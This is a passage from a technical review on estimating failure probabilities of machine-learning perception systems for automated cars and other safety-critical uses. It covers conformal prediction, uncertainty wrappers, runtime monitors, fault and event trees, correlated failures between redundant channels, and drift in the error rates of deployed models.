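The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of input, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes. If 90% of images are easy and their lists contain the right answer 95% of the time, overall coverage can be 90% even when the lists for hard images contain the right answer only 45% of the time. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) found a similar pattern in a mixture of 90% ordinary photographs and 10% corrupted ones. Every method reached 90% overall, but the standard one fell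 short on images where the model was unreliable. The paper's methods did better on those images without producing longer lists.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs that differ from the training data. Some examine the image before it reaches the model, while others measure how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes these detectors from monitors that check the specified operating conditions, such as a rain gauge, and from monitors that try to predict the model's errors directly.

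The distinction matters because, according to the same paper, unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error. A pedestrian detector that has never seen snow in training may still find pedestrians in it, in which case discarding its outputs after an alarm only loses correct ones. The same detector may miss a half-hidden pedestrian on an ordinary sunny street, where nothing is unfamiliar enough to trigger an out-of-distribution detector. Gogulapati's distance score illustrates the second problem. On familiar images, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for plain confidence.

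### Uncertainty wrappers

In 2019, Kläs and Sembach of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, introduced the uncertainty wrapper. It treats the model as a black box and attaches to each output an estimate of the probability that the output is wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls the estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level.

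*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how a wrapper works. One part measures the quality of the input, using factors such as rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. A decision tree then uses these factors, such as whether it is dark or the haze is above a certain level, to assign the input to one of its end points, called leaves. For each leaf, engineers count the model's errors on labelled data and calculate an upper bound on the error probability. Another part estimates the probability that the model is outside its intended scope, for example by using the GPS position to check that a car with a German traffic-sign model is in Germany.

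The leaves are operating conditions whose boundaries an algorithm has chosen, so they suit a risk model better than a confidence score alone. They do not overlap, they cover every input within the intended scope, and each has its own failure probability. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) notes that engineers who follow traditional safety standards fix all failure probabilities at design time, whereas a wrapper supplies one for each output during operation. An analyst can still use the leaves at design time by treating them as the conditions in the law of total probability.

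Groß and colleagues tested a wrapper on real images of German traffic signs, to which they added nine simulated problems, including rain, haze and a steamed-up lens. The classifier was wrong on 7.89% of single images. Taking a majority vote over all images of a sign seen so far reduced this to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. The wrapper also factored in how well the earlier images agreed with the vote. In 65.9% of cases, it could guarantee with 99.9% confidence that the error probability was at most 0.72%, about an eighth of the 5.57% average.

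Multiplying the error probabilities of successive images, as if the errors were independent, gave a highly overconfident result. The binomial formula fails for the same reason when the errors in all 12 images of a No Entry sign share a cause.

Dependence may also affect the wrapper's own guarantee. At 99.9% confidence, a bound of 0.0072 requires about 960 independent observations without an error. The calibration data came from only 392 series of images, each reused with 28 simulated settings. If the calculation treated all these images as independent, the true bound is higher. The test also left out the scope check because every image was within the intended scope.

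*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. The wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, which conformal prediction is not designed to provide. Combining the two gave the best lists of answers. A fault tree needs error probabilities, so the wrapper is more useful for building one than conformal prediction.

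### A monitor trained on degraded images

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to recognise poor conditions instead of individual errors. Their classifier reads speed-limit signs correctly in 98% of ordinary images. They added haze and blur to its 4,110 test images, each at five levels including none, which produced 25 versions of the test set, or 102,750 images in total. They then assigned each version to one of three states based on the classifier's accuracy on it.

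| Accuracy on the version | Response of the car | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Normal driving | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Lower top speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Handover or stop | 3 |

A second network learned to recognise the state from a single image and was correct for 92% of its test images. A monitor that always output "normal" would have been correct for 60%.

This monitor comes closer to detecting a degraded state than a confidence threshold does, because its labels describe conditions that can last over many demands. But its bands are very wide. The "normal" state includes error rates from 2% to 30%, so a failure probability measured in clear weather would not apply to the whole state.

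The 92% is also probably too high for real roads. The test images had the same kinds of haze and blur as the training images. Because the researchers mixed the versions before dividing them, versions of the same photograph could appear in both sets. Poor conditions are also rarer on the road than in the test. If 1% of images came from poor conditions and the monitor were right 92% of the time in both good and poor conditions, about nine out of ten warnings would be false. Vardal and colleagues recognise that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that gives too many false warnings, and suggest that it give a warning only after several high-risk images.

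### Confidence in changed conditions

The main objection to all these scores is that they come from models trained on a limited range of conditions. If a network's training data included no thick smoke, the network could not have learned that it performs badly in smoke. Its confidence may stay high, and the system would then treat its worst condition as normal.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 image-recognition networks on four sets of satellite and aerial images. The researchers trained a small final layer for each network on clear images, then added simulated blur, cloud and sensor noise. The table gives the average accuracy at severity levels 3 and 5 out of 5.

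| | Clear images | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Cloud | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. The average calibration error was below 0.04 on clear images, but under level 3 cloud it was above 0.2 for 15 of the 16 networks. Temperature scaling, with its constant fitted on clear images, made no difference. For the networks originally trained on satellite images, the calibration error under level 3 cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

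As conditions worsened, the accuracy gained by rejecting the least confident 10% of answers also shrank to zero, and it became negative for the most overconfident networks. Part of this decline is arithmetic. At an accuracy of 0.84, rejecting 10% of answers can raise accuracy to 0.93 at most, but at 0.15 it can raise it only to 0.17. The number of confident errors is a better measure of the danger. On average, 9.9% of the altered images changed the network's internal activity by more than the median amount and still received a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.9, which a threshold of 0.9 would accept.

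Other tests had similar results. Rabanser and Papernot found that abstention became less effective as photographs became more corrupted and when a cancer-detection model received images from a different hospital. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), standard conformal prediction "fails everywhere under shift" on a well-known set of corrupted photographs. Versions that allow for some shift did better, but they also got worse as the corruption increased, and allowing for more shift makes their lists of possible answers longer.

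Suppose the detector also faces 100 demands in thick smoke, in addition to the earlier 10,000. It is wrong on 60 of them, and the threshold rejects only 10, including 6 errors. The system then accepts 90 outputs in smoke, of which 54 are wrong, in addition to the 90 errors it accepted earlier. Smoke accounts for 1% of demands but 38% of accepted errors. The selective error rate in smoke is 54/90, or 60%, so an analyst who applied the earlier rate of 0.98% would underestimate the risk there by a factor of about 60.

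The evidence supports a slightly weaker version of the objection, because it does not show that systems are more likely to accept outputs in unfamiliar conditions than in familiar ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, confidence tended to fall as the images changed, but far too little, though one network's calibration error was only 0.09 under level 3 cloud. Blur was also much less harmful than cloud or noise. The changes were simulated, and fully retrained networks might behave differently. Even the weaker version rules out applying a selective error rate from ordinary tests to conditions that those tests did not include.

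### Independent monitors and their limits

One response is to judge the model by something independent of its confidence. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents a monitor for a widely used object detector. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with the output of DINO, a separate general-purpose vision model, and rejects an image if the two representations of it disagree. It was trained on images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone.

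With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of people that the detector found in accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the same threshold to six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons, sketches and photographs in bad weather, and the detector found an average of only 34.2% of the people in accepted images. With a simpler monitor based on distance from the training images, the detector found 65.1% on ordinary photographs and 32.8% on the unusual images. The new monitor's lead shrank from 19 percentage points on ordinary photographs to about one on the unusual images, where it was most needed. Cartoons are irrelevant to driving, but even in bad weather the detector found only 71.4% of the people in images that the monitor had accepted.

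This monitor is only partly independent, because it uses the same image as the detector. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, a second vision model cannot find her either. A rain gauge or GPS receiver avoids that problem but measures only the conditions engineers installed it to detect.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, show how much credit a monitor can earn in a safety calculation. They count a failure only if the model gives a dangerous wrong output without a warning:

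P(failure without warning) ≤ f · (1 − s − d) + s,

where f is the upper bound on the model's failure rate in tests, s the probability that it is outside its intended scope, and d the share of its failures within that scope that the monitor detects. They assume that the model always fails outside its scope, since nobody can test a representative sample of everything that might occur there.

In their example, a model may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, and s is 0.0005. Without a monitor, f can be at most 0.0015. They then add a hypothetical monitor that detects 85 of 200 failures in a test, or 42.5%. To be cautious, they set d to the lower confidence bound of 30%, and the limit on f rises to 0.0021. The formula ignores correct outputs that the monitor rejects, so a monitor that rejected everything would get the best result. An analyst should therefore also report coverage.

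Kläs and colleagues also give credit for a GPS check. If half of the out-of-scope cases occur because the car has left Germany, and GPS detects 99% of those, the limit on f rises to 0.0025. They give no such credit to advanced out-of-scope detectors, although they recommend them as a "last line of defense". Engineers can measure how often these detectors raise false alarms on familiar inputs, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs to measure how many the detectors catch.

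This rule also suits confidence thresholds. An analyst can credit a threshold only in conditions where someone has counted all four outcomes. In the smoke example, an analyst without test data from smoke would assume that the system accepts all 100 outputs and that all of them are wrong. The share of demands with an accepted error would then be 190/10,100 = 1.9%, compared with an actual 1.4%. That estimate is too high, but assuming that smoke was no different from ordinary conditions would give 0.9%, which is too low.

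## Entering the states in fault trees and event trees

After defining a detector's states and estimating their probabilities, an analyst still has to connect them to the rest of the system. The states become basic events in a fault tree and branches in an event tree. The most serious errors arise when one condition, such as fog, degrades two safeguards at once.

### Three states as basic events

Suppose a pedestrian detector is in its normal state on 89.9% of encounters, degraded on 10%, and failed, with no output at all, on 0.1%. It misses 0.1% of pedestrians in the normal state, 9.1% in the degraded state and everyone in the failed state. A fault tree for "the detector misses a pedestrian" then has three basic events under an OR gate:

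- normal and misses: 0.899 × 0.001 = 0.0009
- degraded and misses: 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.0091
- failed: 0.001 × 1 = 0.0010

The total is 0.0110. An analyst who connected the degraded state directly to the OR gate would count every encounter in fog as a miss and get 0.102, about nine times the correct total.

The three events are mutually exclusive, so *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives any two of them zero probability of occurring together, and their probabilities add. Standard fault trees treat basic events as independent, which allows the detector to be degraded and failed at the same time. This assumption barely changes the result under an OR gate (the total becomes 0.01098), but it can change it greatly under an AND gate.

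*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) describes how a fault tree can represent a component that fails either open or shorted. The analyst enters two yes-or-no events and adds a non-standard gate that prevents both from occurring together. A Bayesian network, which gives each variable a table of probabilities that depend on its causes, doesn't need the extra gate because one variable can have three values (working, open and shorted).

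### Branching on the operating condition first

In an event tree, the analyst can put the operating condition on the first branch and make every later probability conditional on it. Suppose that ten times a year a car approaches a pedestrian who is about to cross the road. Conditions are normal on 90% of these approaches and degraded on 10%. The example leaves out the failed state to keep the tree small.

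On the degraded branch, a monitor like those in the previous section detects the problem 80% of the time. The car then slows down (60% of detections), hands over to the driver (30%) or stops (10%). If the monitor detects nothing, the car drives on at full speed with a detector that misses 9.1% of pedestrians. Harm here means any collision, including one from behind while the car is stopping. All the figures are invented.

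| Path | Share of approaches | Probability of harm on this path | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.00090 |
| Degraded, undetected | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.00182 |
| Degraded, detected, car slows down | 0.048 | 0.020 | 0.00096 |
| Degraded, detected, driver takes over | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.00072 |
| Degraded, detected, car stops | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |
| **All** | **1.000** | | **0.00444** |

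At ten approaches a year, the expected number of collisions is 0.044 a year, compared with 0.1 without the monitor. Undetected degradation occurs in 2% of approaches but causes 41% of the harm. A perfect monitor would still leave 0.00305 collisions per approach, because the fallbacks can also fail. False warnings would add about 0.0004 collisions per approach if the monitor gave one on 5% of normal approaches and the car's response then led to harm 1% of the time.

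If some collisions are much worse than others, the analyst should keep the paths separate instead of adding them up. A low-speed rear-end collision, for example, is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, acknowledge that detected failures may be less serious than undetected ones because a higher authority can take control. But they assume that no such authority could handle the failure of a critical function. In the event tree, that assumption would set the probability of harm to 1 on all three detected paths, which is too pessimistic for a car that can slow down.

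### Fallbacks that fail in the same fog

The probability that a fallback fails should be estimated from tests in the conditions that trigger the fallback. A car that uses its cameras to find a place to stop may do so well in sunshine but badly in the fog that made stopping necessary.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called transferability. It is a driverless car's ability to transfer control to a fallback and reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, before a fault causes a hazard. Each estimate applies to a stated operating condition, type of fault, traffic scene, manoeuvre and time limit. Engineers record how long the car takes to detect the fault, start the fallback and finish it, and where the car stops.

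Shinde and colleagues base their ratings on the lower confidence bound of the success probability, which gives less weight to small test samples. Suppose the 2% for slowing down came from 4 failures in 200 tests. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is then about 4.5%, and using it raises the event tree's total from 0.00444 to 0.00564.

They also compare the fallback engineers designed with the one the evidence supports. Their scale runs from T0, a seamless transfer, to T3, no achievable fallback. If a car is designed to pull over reliably (T1) but a blocked shoulder leaves it only an uncertain stop in its lane (T2), the gap is one class. The classes have no fixed numerical thresholds, so an event tree needs the underlying success probabilities.

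A stop can also be the wrong response. *Automated vehicles* (2026) warns that stopping may not suit every abnormal event and may leave the car in an unacceptable position. It suggests keeping the car off roads where this could happen, or letting it continue with reduced function to a better place, which takes longer. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that a minimal risk condition is not a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted limit. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), some faults require the car to keep driving in a degraded mode, while others require only that it can stop. The three detected paths therefore need separate evidence.

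### The objection that fault trees are for hardware

Pai argues that a fault tree can include a detector's insufficient performance, even though aviation's recommended practice reserves fault trees for hardware failures. In Pai's view, a fault tree can use any failure probability that has a sound justification, whatever its origin.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) applies the same reasoning to conventional software, whose failures are also systematic but depend on inputs that nobody can predict with certainty. The nuclear industry already uses this reasoning. The software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor had a required failure probability of 1 in 10,000 demands, and the regulator accepted 1 in 1,000 after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable.

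Multiplying the failure probabilities of two detectors requires them to fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee note that hardware designers assume independence because components degrade separately. That reasoning doesn't justify the multiplication for two detectors on the same car, because both face the same weather.

### Two channels and the trap of multiplying averages

Suppose a car has two detection channels and fails to brake only if both miss the pedestrian. Each channel misses 0.1% of pedestrians in normal conditions, which hold 90% of the time, and 9.1% in degraded conditions. Each therefore misses

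0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01,

or 1% of pedestrians overall. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the channels are independent within each condition, the correct calculation multiplies their miss rates there first and averages afterwards:

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.0000009 + 0.0008281 = 0.00083.

Both channels miss about 8.3 pedestrians in 10,000, more than eight times the first estimate. The second channel is still worthwhile, because one channel alone would miss 100.

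The first calculation is wrong because it counts the 10% probability of fog twice. It squares 0.1 × 0.091, as if fog occurred independently for each channel. To avoid this in a fault tree, the analyst can enter "degraded conditions" as one basic event that appears under both channels. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) explains that such repeated events are physically the same event and are the exception to the rule that basic events are independent. Software that handles repeated events correctly then counts the 0.1 only once.

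The size of the error follows from a short derivation. Let a(c) and b(c) be the two channels' failure probabilities in condition c, and A and B their overall averages. Then

P(both fail) = Σ P(c) · a(c) · b(c).

Writing a(c) as A + (a(c) − A), doing the same for b(c), and multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them vanish because deviations from an average add up to zero when weighted by P(c). That leaves

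P(both fail) = A · B + Σ P(c) · (a(c) − A) · (b(c) − B).

The last sum is the covariance of the two failure probabilities. In the example, each channel's failure probability is 0.009 below its average in normal conditions and 0.081 above it in degraded ones. The covariance is 0.9 × 0.009² + 0.1 × 0.081² = 0.00073, and adding A · B = 0.0001 gives 0.00083 again.

Using only two states can still hide covariance between the channels. Suppose half of the degraded encounters happen in thin fog, where each channel has a miss rate of 2.1%, and half in thick fog, where each has a miss rate of 16.1%. The average is still 9.1%, but both channels miss about 13 pedestrians in 10,000 instead of 8.3.

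*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's safety process, includes a similar calculation for a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In a sample of 1,000 encounters, the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. Assuming the sensors' misses are independent, the example puts the probability that the car does not brake at 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system as a unit would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure. The example presents independence as an assumption for a first analysis, and three misses are far too few to test it. If all the misses occurred in the same 10% of conditions, the sensors' miss rates there would be ten times their averages, and the probability that the car does not brake would be about 1.1 in 10,000 overall.

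### Coincident failures in software

Eckhardt and Lee derived the same extra term for programs that separate teams write to one specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input x. For two randomly chosen programs,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. They illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but they land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

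Larger differences in difficulty have larger effects. In one hypothetical population, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would reduce this rate to below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty included, reaching that level takes seventeen programs.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficult inputs, so a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Suppose a camera misses 9.1% of pedestrians in the dark and a lidar misses 9.1% in heavy daytime rain. Each condition holds 10% of the time, and each sensor otherwise misses 0.1%. Both sensors then miss the same pedestrian in about 2 of 100,000 cases, a fifth of the rate found by multiplying their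 average miss rates. Much of that advantage would disappear if the heavy rain fell mainly at night.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and recommend measuring dependence. They describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found far too many simultaneous failures for the versions to be failing independently. On average, groups of three versions with majority voting were still about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

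*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated this kind of test with programs written by AI agents. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Using different agents, models or programming languages did not guarantee different failures. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and Miller's model to neural networks, where fog or blur can make an image difficult for several networks at once.

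### When time in a state matters

The event tree uses only the share of approaches in each state. This is enough if the probability of harm depends only on the state at that moment, but sometimes the order of events or the time spent in a state also matters. If the monitor breaks before fog arrives, the car drives into the fog at full speed, but if the monitor breaks after the car has slowed down, the failure may do no harm, even though the final states are the same. *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops* (2016) points out that classic methods use only the final states and ignore their history. Dynamic fault trees have extra gates that represent the order of events.

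A Markov model handles time by letting a component move between states at fixed rates that depend only on its present state. Suppose fog begins 0.2 times per hour of normal driving and lasts 33 minutes on average, so it ends at a rate of 1.8 an hour. The monitor takes about 8 minutes on average to detect it, a rate of 7.2 an hour. Let N, U and D be the shares of time spent in normal conditions, undetected degradation and detected degradation. In the long run, the car enters each state as often as it leaves it:

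0.2 · N = (7.2 + 1.8) · U, 7.2 · U = 1.8 · D, and N + U + D = 1.

The solution is N = 0.90, U = 0.02 and D = 0.08, the same shares as in the event tree. If the fog instead comes in patches that are ten times as frequent and a tenth as long, degraded conditions still hold 10% of the time. But many patches end before the monitor reacts, so U rises to 0.071 and D falls to 0.029. If approaches to pedestrians are spread evenly over time, the probability of harm rises from 0.0044 to 0.0080. An analyst who kept the 80% detection rate in the event tree would miss this increase.

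### A state model of road hazards

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger state model of an automated car in traffic. Its eight main states depend on whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling above or below 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The car may detect a hazard immediately, or overlook it at first and detect it late. An accident ends the run and counts as serious if the car was in a fast state and minor if it was in a slow one.

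The researchers estimated the transition rates between the main states from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. They took the average time a hazard remains overlooked, between 0.8 and 2.9 seconds, from their earlier work. They then calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours of driving.

In the first study, perception missed 1 hazard in 1,000, and the planning software worked perfectly whenever a hazard was detected immediately. The probability of a serious accident was 0.001, and that of a minor one was 0.0012. Lowering the miss rate to 1 in 10,000 reduced both probabilities about tenfold. The same miss probability contributed more to serious accidents during fast driving between intersections than in any other situation, so Popov and colleagues recommend improving perception there first.

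In the second study, perception was perfect, but the planner failed at a rate of 0.00001 per hour while a hazard was present. The probability of an accident of either kind exceeded 3%. In the last study, both perception and the planner could fail, and the planner's failure rate after timely detection largely determined the result.

That conclusion depends on how often a late detection ends in a crash, for which Popov and colleagues had no suitable data. They tried several crash rates, the highest listed being 0.001 an hour. If a hazard lasts another five seconds after the car detects it, that rate gives about one crash in 700,000 late detections. This seems far too low for a car that has just overlooked a braking vehicle at more than 54 km/h, and a higher rate would make perception matter more.

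The eight states also leave out weather, so the model does not account for fog making hazards both more common and harder to detect. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that hazardous surroundings may be especially difficult for perception, and they expect the method to work with tens of thousands of states. Estimating the transition rates would be harder than solving the model. Even with eight states, 7 of the 56 possible transitions never occurred in their data, and another 4 occurred between one and four times each.

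## Whether failure rates for these states are stable

The probabilities in a fault tree come from past records, but the analyst uses them to estimate future harm. This works only if those probabilities stay roughly the same. The weather, the traffic, the cameras and the model itself all change, and any of these changes can alter a trained network's failure rate within weeks, even though the network does not wear out as a valve does.

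### What a constant rate assumes

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the standard calculation. Suppose a program processes K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same probability p. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is

P(failure within t hours) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt),

where Kp is the failure rate. A detector that meets six pedestrians an hour and fails on 1 in 1,000 has a failure rate of 0.006 an hour and a 45% chance of at least one failure in 100 hours.

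The calculation assumes that the model, the mix of inputs and the definition of failure stay the same, and that failures do not cluster. For a learned component, each assumption tends to stop holding eventually. Developers retrain the model. The mix of inputs changes when a car that spent the summer in Phoenix spends the winter in Detroit. The definition of failure changes when engineers raise the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.7, which quadruples the recorded miss rate. The definition changed even in the nuclear valve data, because the studies stopped counting degraded valves in 2016.

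Clustering is harder to notice because it doesn't change the long-run average. If a detector fails 60 times in 10,000 hours, the rate is 0.006 failures an hour whether the failures are scattered or come in groups of ten during six storms. But six storms are much weaker evidence about the rate than 60 separate failures. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is about 13% of the rate for the scattered failures and 41% for the six storms.

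Clustering also weakens the evidence from a long run without failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate how confident an assessor can be that a safety monitor fails on at most 1% of its decisions. If the assessor is certain that the decisions are independent, confidence rises with every success. If the assessor doubts their independence at all, the worst-case confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A poor monitor can produce a very long run of successes if conditions stay easy.

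### A change of mix or a change of error rate

By the law of total probability, a failure rate depends on each condition's share of demands and the error rate within that condition, and either can change. The invented figures below describe a pedestrian detector before and after two different changes.

| | Share of encounters in rain | Miss rate, dry | Miss rate, rain | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
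| Original | 10% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0019 |
| Wetter season | 30% | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0037 |
| New windscreen | 10% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.0037 |

In the wetter season, the analyst can take the new share of rain from weather records, keep the old miss rates, and calculate the correct overall miss rate: 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.010 = 0.0037. This method, called reweighting, requires no new tests of the detector.

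Now suppose the weather stays the same but a workshop fits windscreens with a coating that scatters light when wet. The overall miss rate rises just as much, but the weather records show no change, so reweighting still gives 0.0019. Only new, labelled encounters in the rain would reveal the problem. If the wetter season then arrives, the true miss rate is 0.0091, while reweighting with the old rates gives 0.0037.

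Because a frozen network is a fixed function, the higher miss rate in rain must come from a change in the images it receives. An analyst who knew about the windscreens could split "rain" into two conditions and reweight. Reweighting fails, however, if the right answer to the same input changes. For example, once fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, a payment that would have been harmless last year may be fraudulent this year, and dividing the payments more finely will not correct the old error rate.

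Hospitals have seen both kinds of change. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one algorithm on breast X-rays from three makes of machine. Giving each make its own threshold reduced flagged examinations by nearly a third. A hospital knows which machine took each image, so it can treat the machine as an operating condition and reweight when it moves patients between machines, but it can't do this for a fourth make that nobody has tested. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms and then ran it live at 12 sites. The live cases differed enough from the past ones that the threshold needed recalibrating.

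### Clustering in 479 disengagements

Companies that test automated cars on California's public roads have to report disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of them, from four companies, between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company they fitted the model

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where β is the monthly trend. A β of −0.021, for example, means that the rate per mile falls by about 2% a month.

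To judge whether a trend is real, an analyst needs to know how much the monthly counts vary by chance. If disengagements occur independently, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The dispersion statistic tests this:

φ = [Σ (observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of months − number of fitted parameters).

If φ, the variance of the counts divided by their mean, is near 1, the counts are consistent with independent events. Suppose a company averages four disengagements a month for six months. Monthly counts of 2, 6, 4, 7, 2 and 3 give φ = (22/4)/5 = 1.1. Counts of 1, 9, 2, 8, 1 and 3 have the same total but give φ = (64/4)/5 = 3.2.

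| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly trend β | Dispersion φ | Standard error of β, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Taken at face value, Waymo's trend is a fall of nearly 40% in its rate over the two years. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the trend's standard error is 0.011, which puts it 1.9 standard errors below zero. Chance alone would produce a trend at least that large about 6% of the time, a borderline result. But the variance of Waymo's counts is about twice what a Poisson distribution would give, which raises the standard error by a factor of √2.03 = 1.42, to 0.016. The trend is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, and chance would produce one at least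 that large about 19% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1% a month. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain after the correction. Pony AI's counts have the highest dispersion, but its rate fell by about 14% a month. Zoox's rate was flat over fewer than 100,000 miles, too short a distance to say much about its trend.

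Dispersion may be high because disengagements cluster in time, or because a company changed its routes or fleet between months. The correction widens the margin of error but does not show which of these caused the variation.

Disengagements are different from crashes. A cautious test driver may take over when there is no danger, and the records leave out dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupted. The data are also seven years old. Developers normally revise their software during such testing, so the trends reflect how quickly the companies improved more than how stable an unchanged model is.

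### Unchanged models in service

Medicine offers better evidence on unaltered models. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, in which they made about 1.8 million predictions. The study excluded systems that developers had retrained or given new thresholds.

The table gives two measures of accuracy. The AUROC shows how often the system ranks a patient who has the predicted outcome above one who does not. The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high predictions too high and low predictions too low.

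| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope before deployment | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

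Calibration deteriorated first in systems A and B. Their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 in the first six months, while their AUROC fell by only 0.01. A hospital that calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed level could therefore have missed more patients or raised more false alarms, even though the systems still ranked patients almost as well as before. System D lost more of its ability to rank patients, eventually putting 21% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 14% before deployment.

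The decline in calibration had little to do with changes in patient demographics. It was more closely associated with missing inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the system ran, and with late data. Reweighting by type of patient would probably have missed most of the decline. The hospital could see missing inputs immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks. These are associations within one organisation, and neither measure in the table is a failure probability. For a risk model, an analyst would need the share of patients missed at each system's threshold.

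Such warning signs do not always work. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tested a mobile operator's model that predicts which customers will leave. The model met its targets for up to five months and then fell below them. Its precision had already dropped sharply in the second test period, and neither missing values nor the measured shift in the inputs explained the drop.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked an unchanged fraud detector over four successive periods. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The steepest fall came when the share of fraudulent cases dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers F1 even if the detector recognises fraud equally well, but a drop of that size can lower it by at most 10%. Retrained versions did better but also declined, and the best scored 0.22 in the last period.

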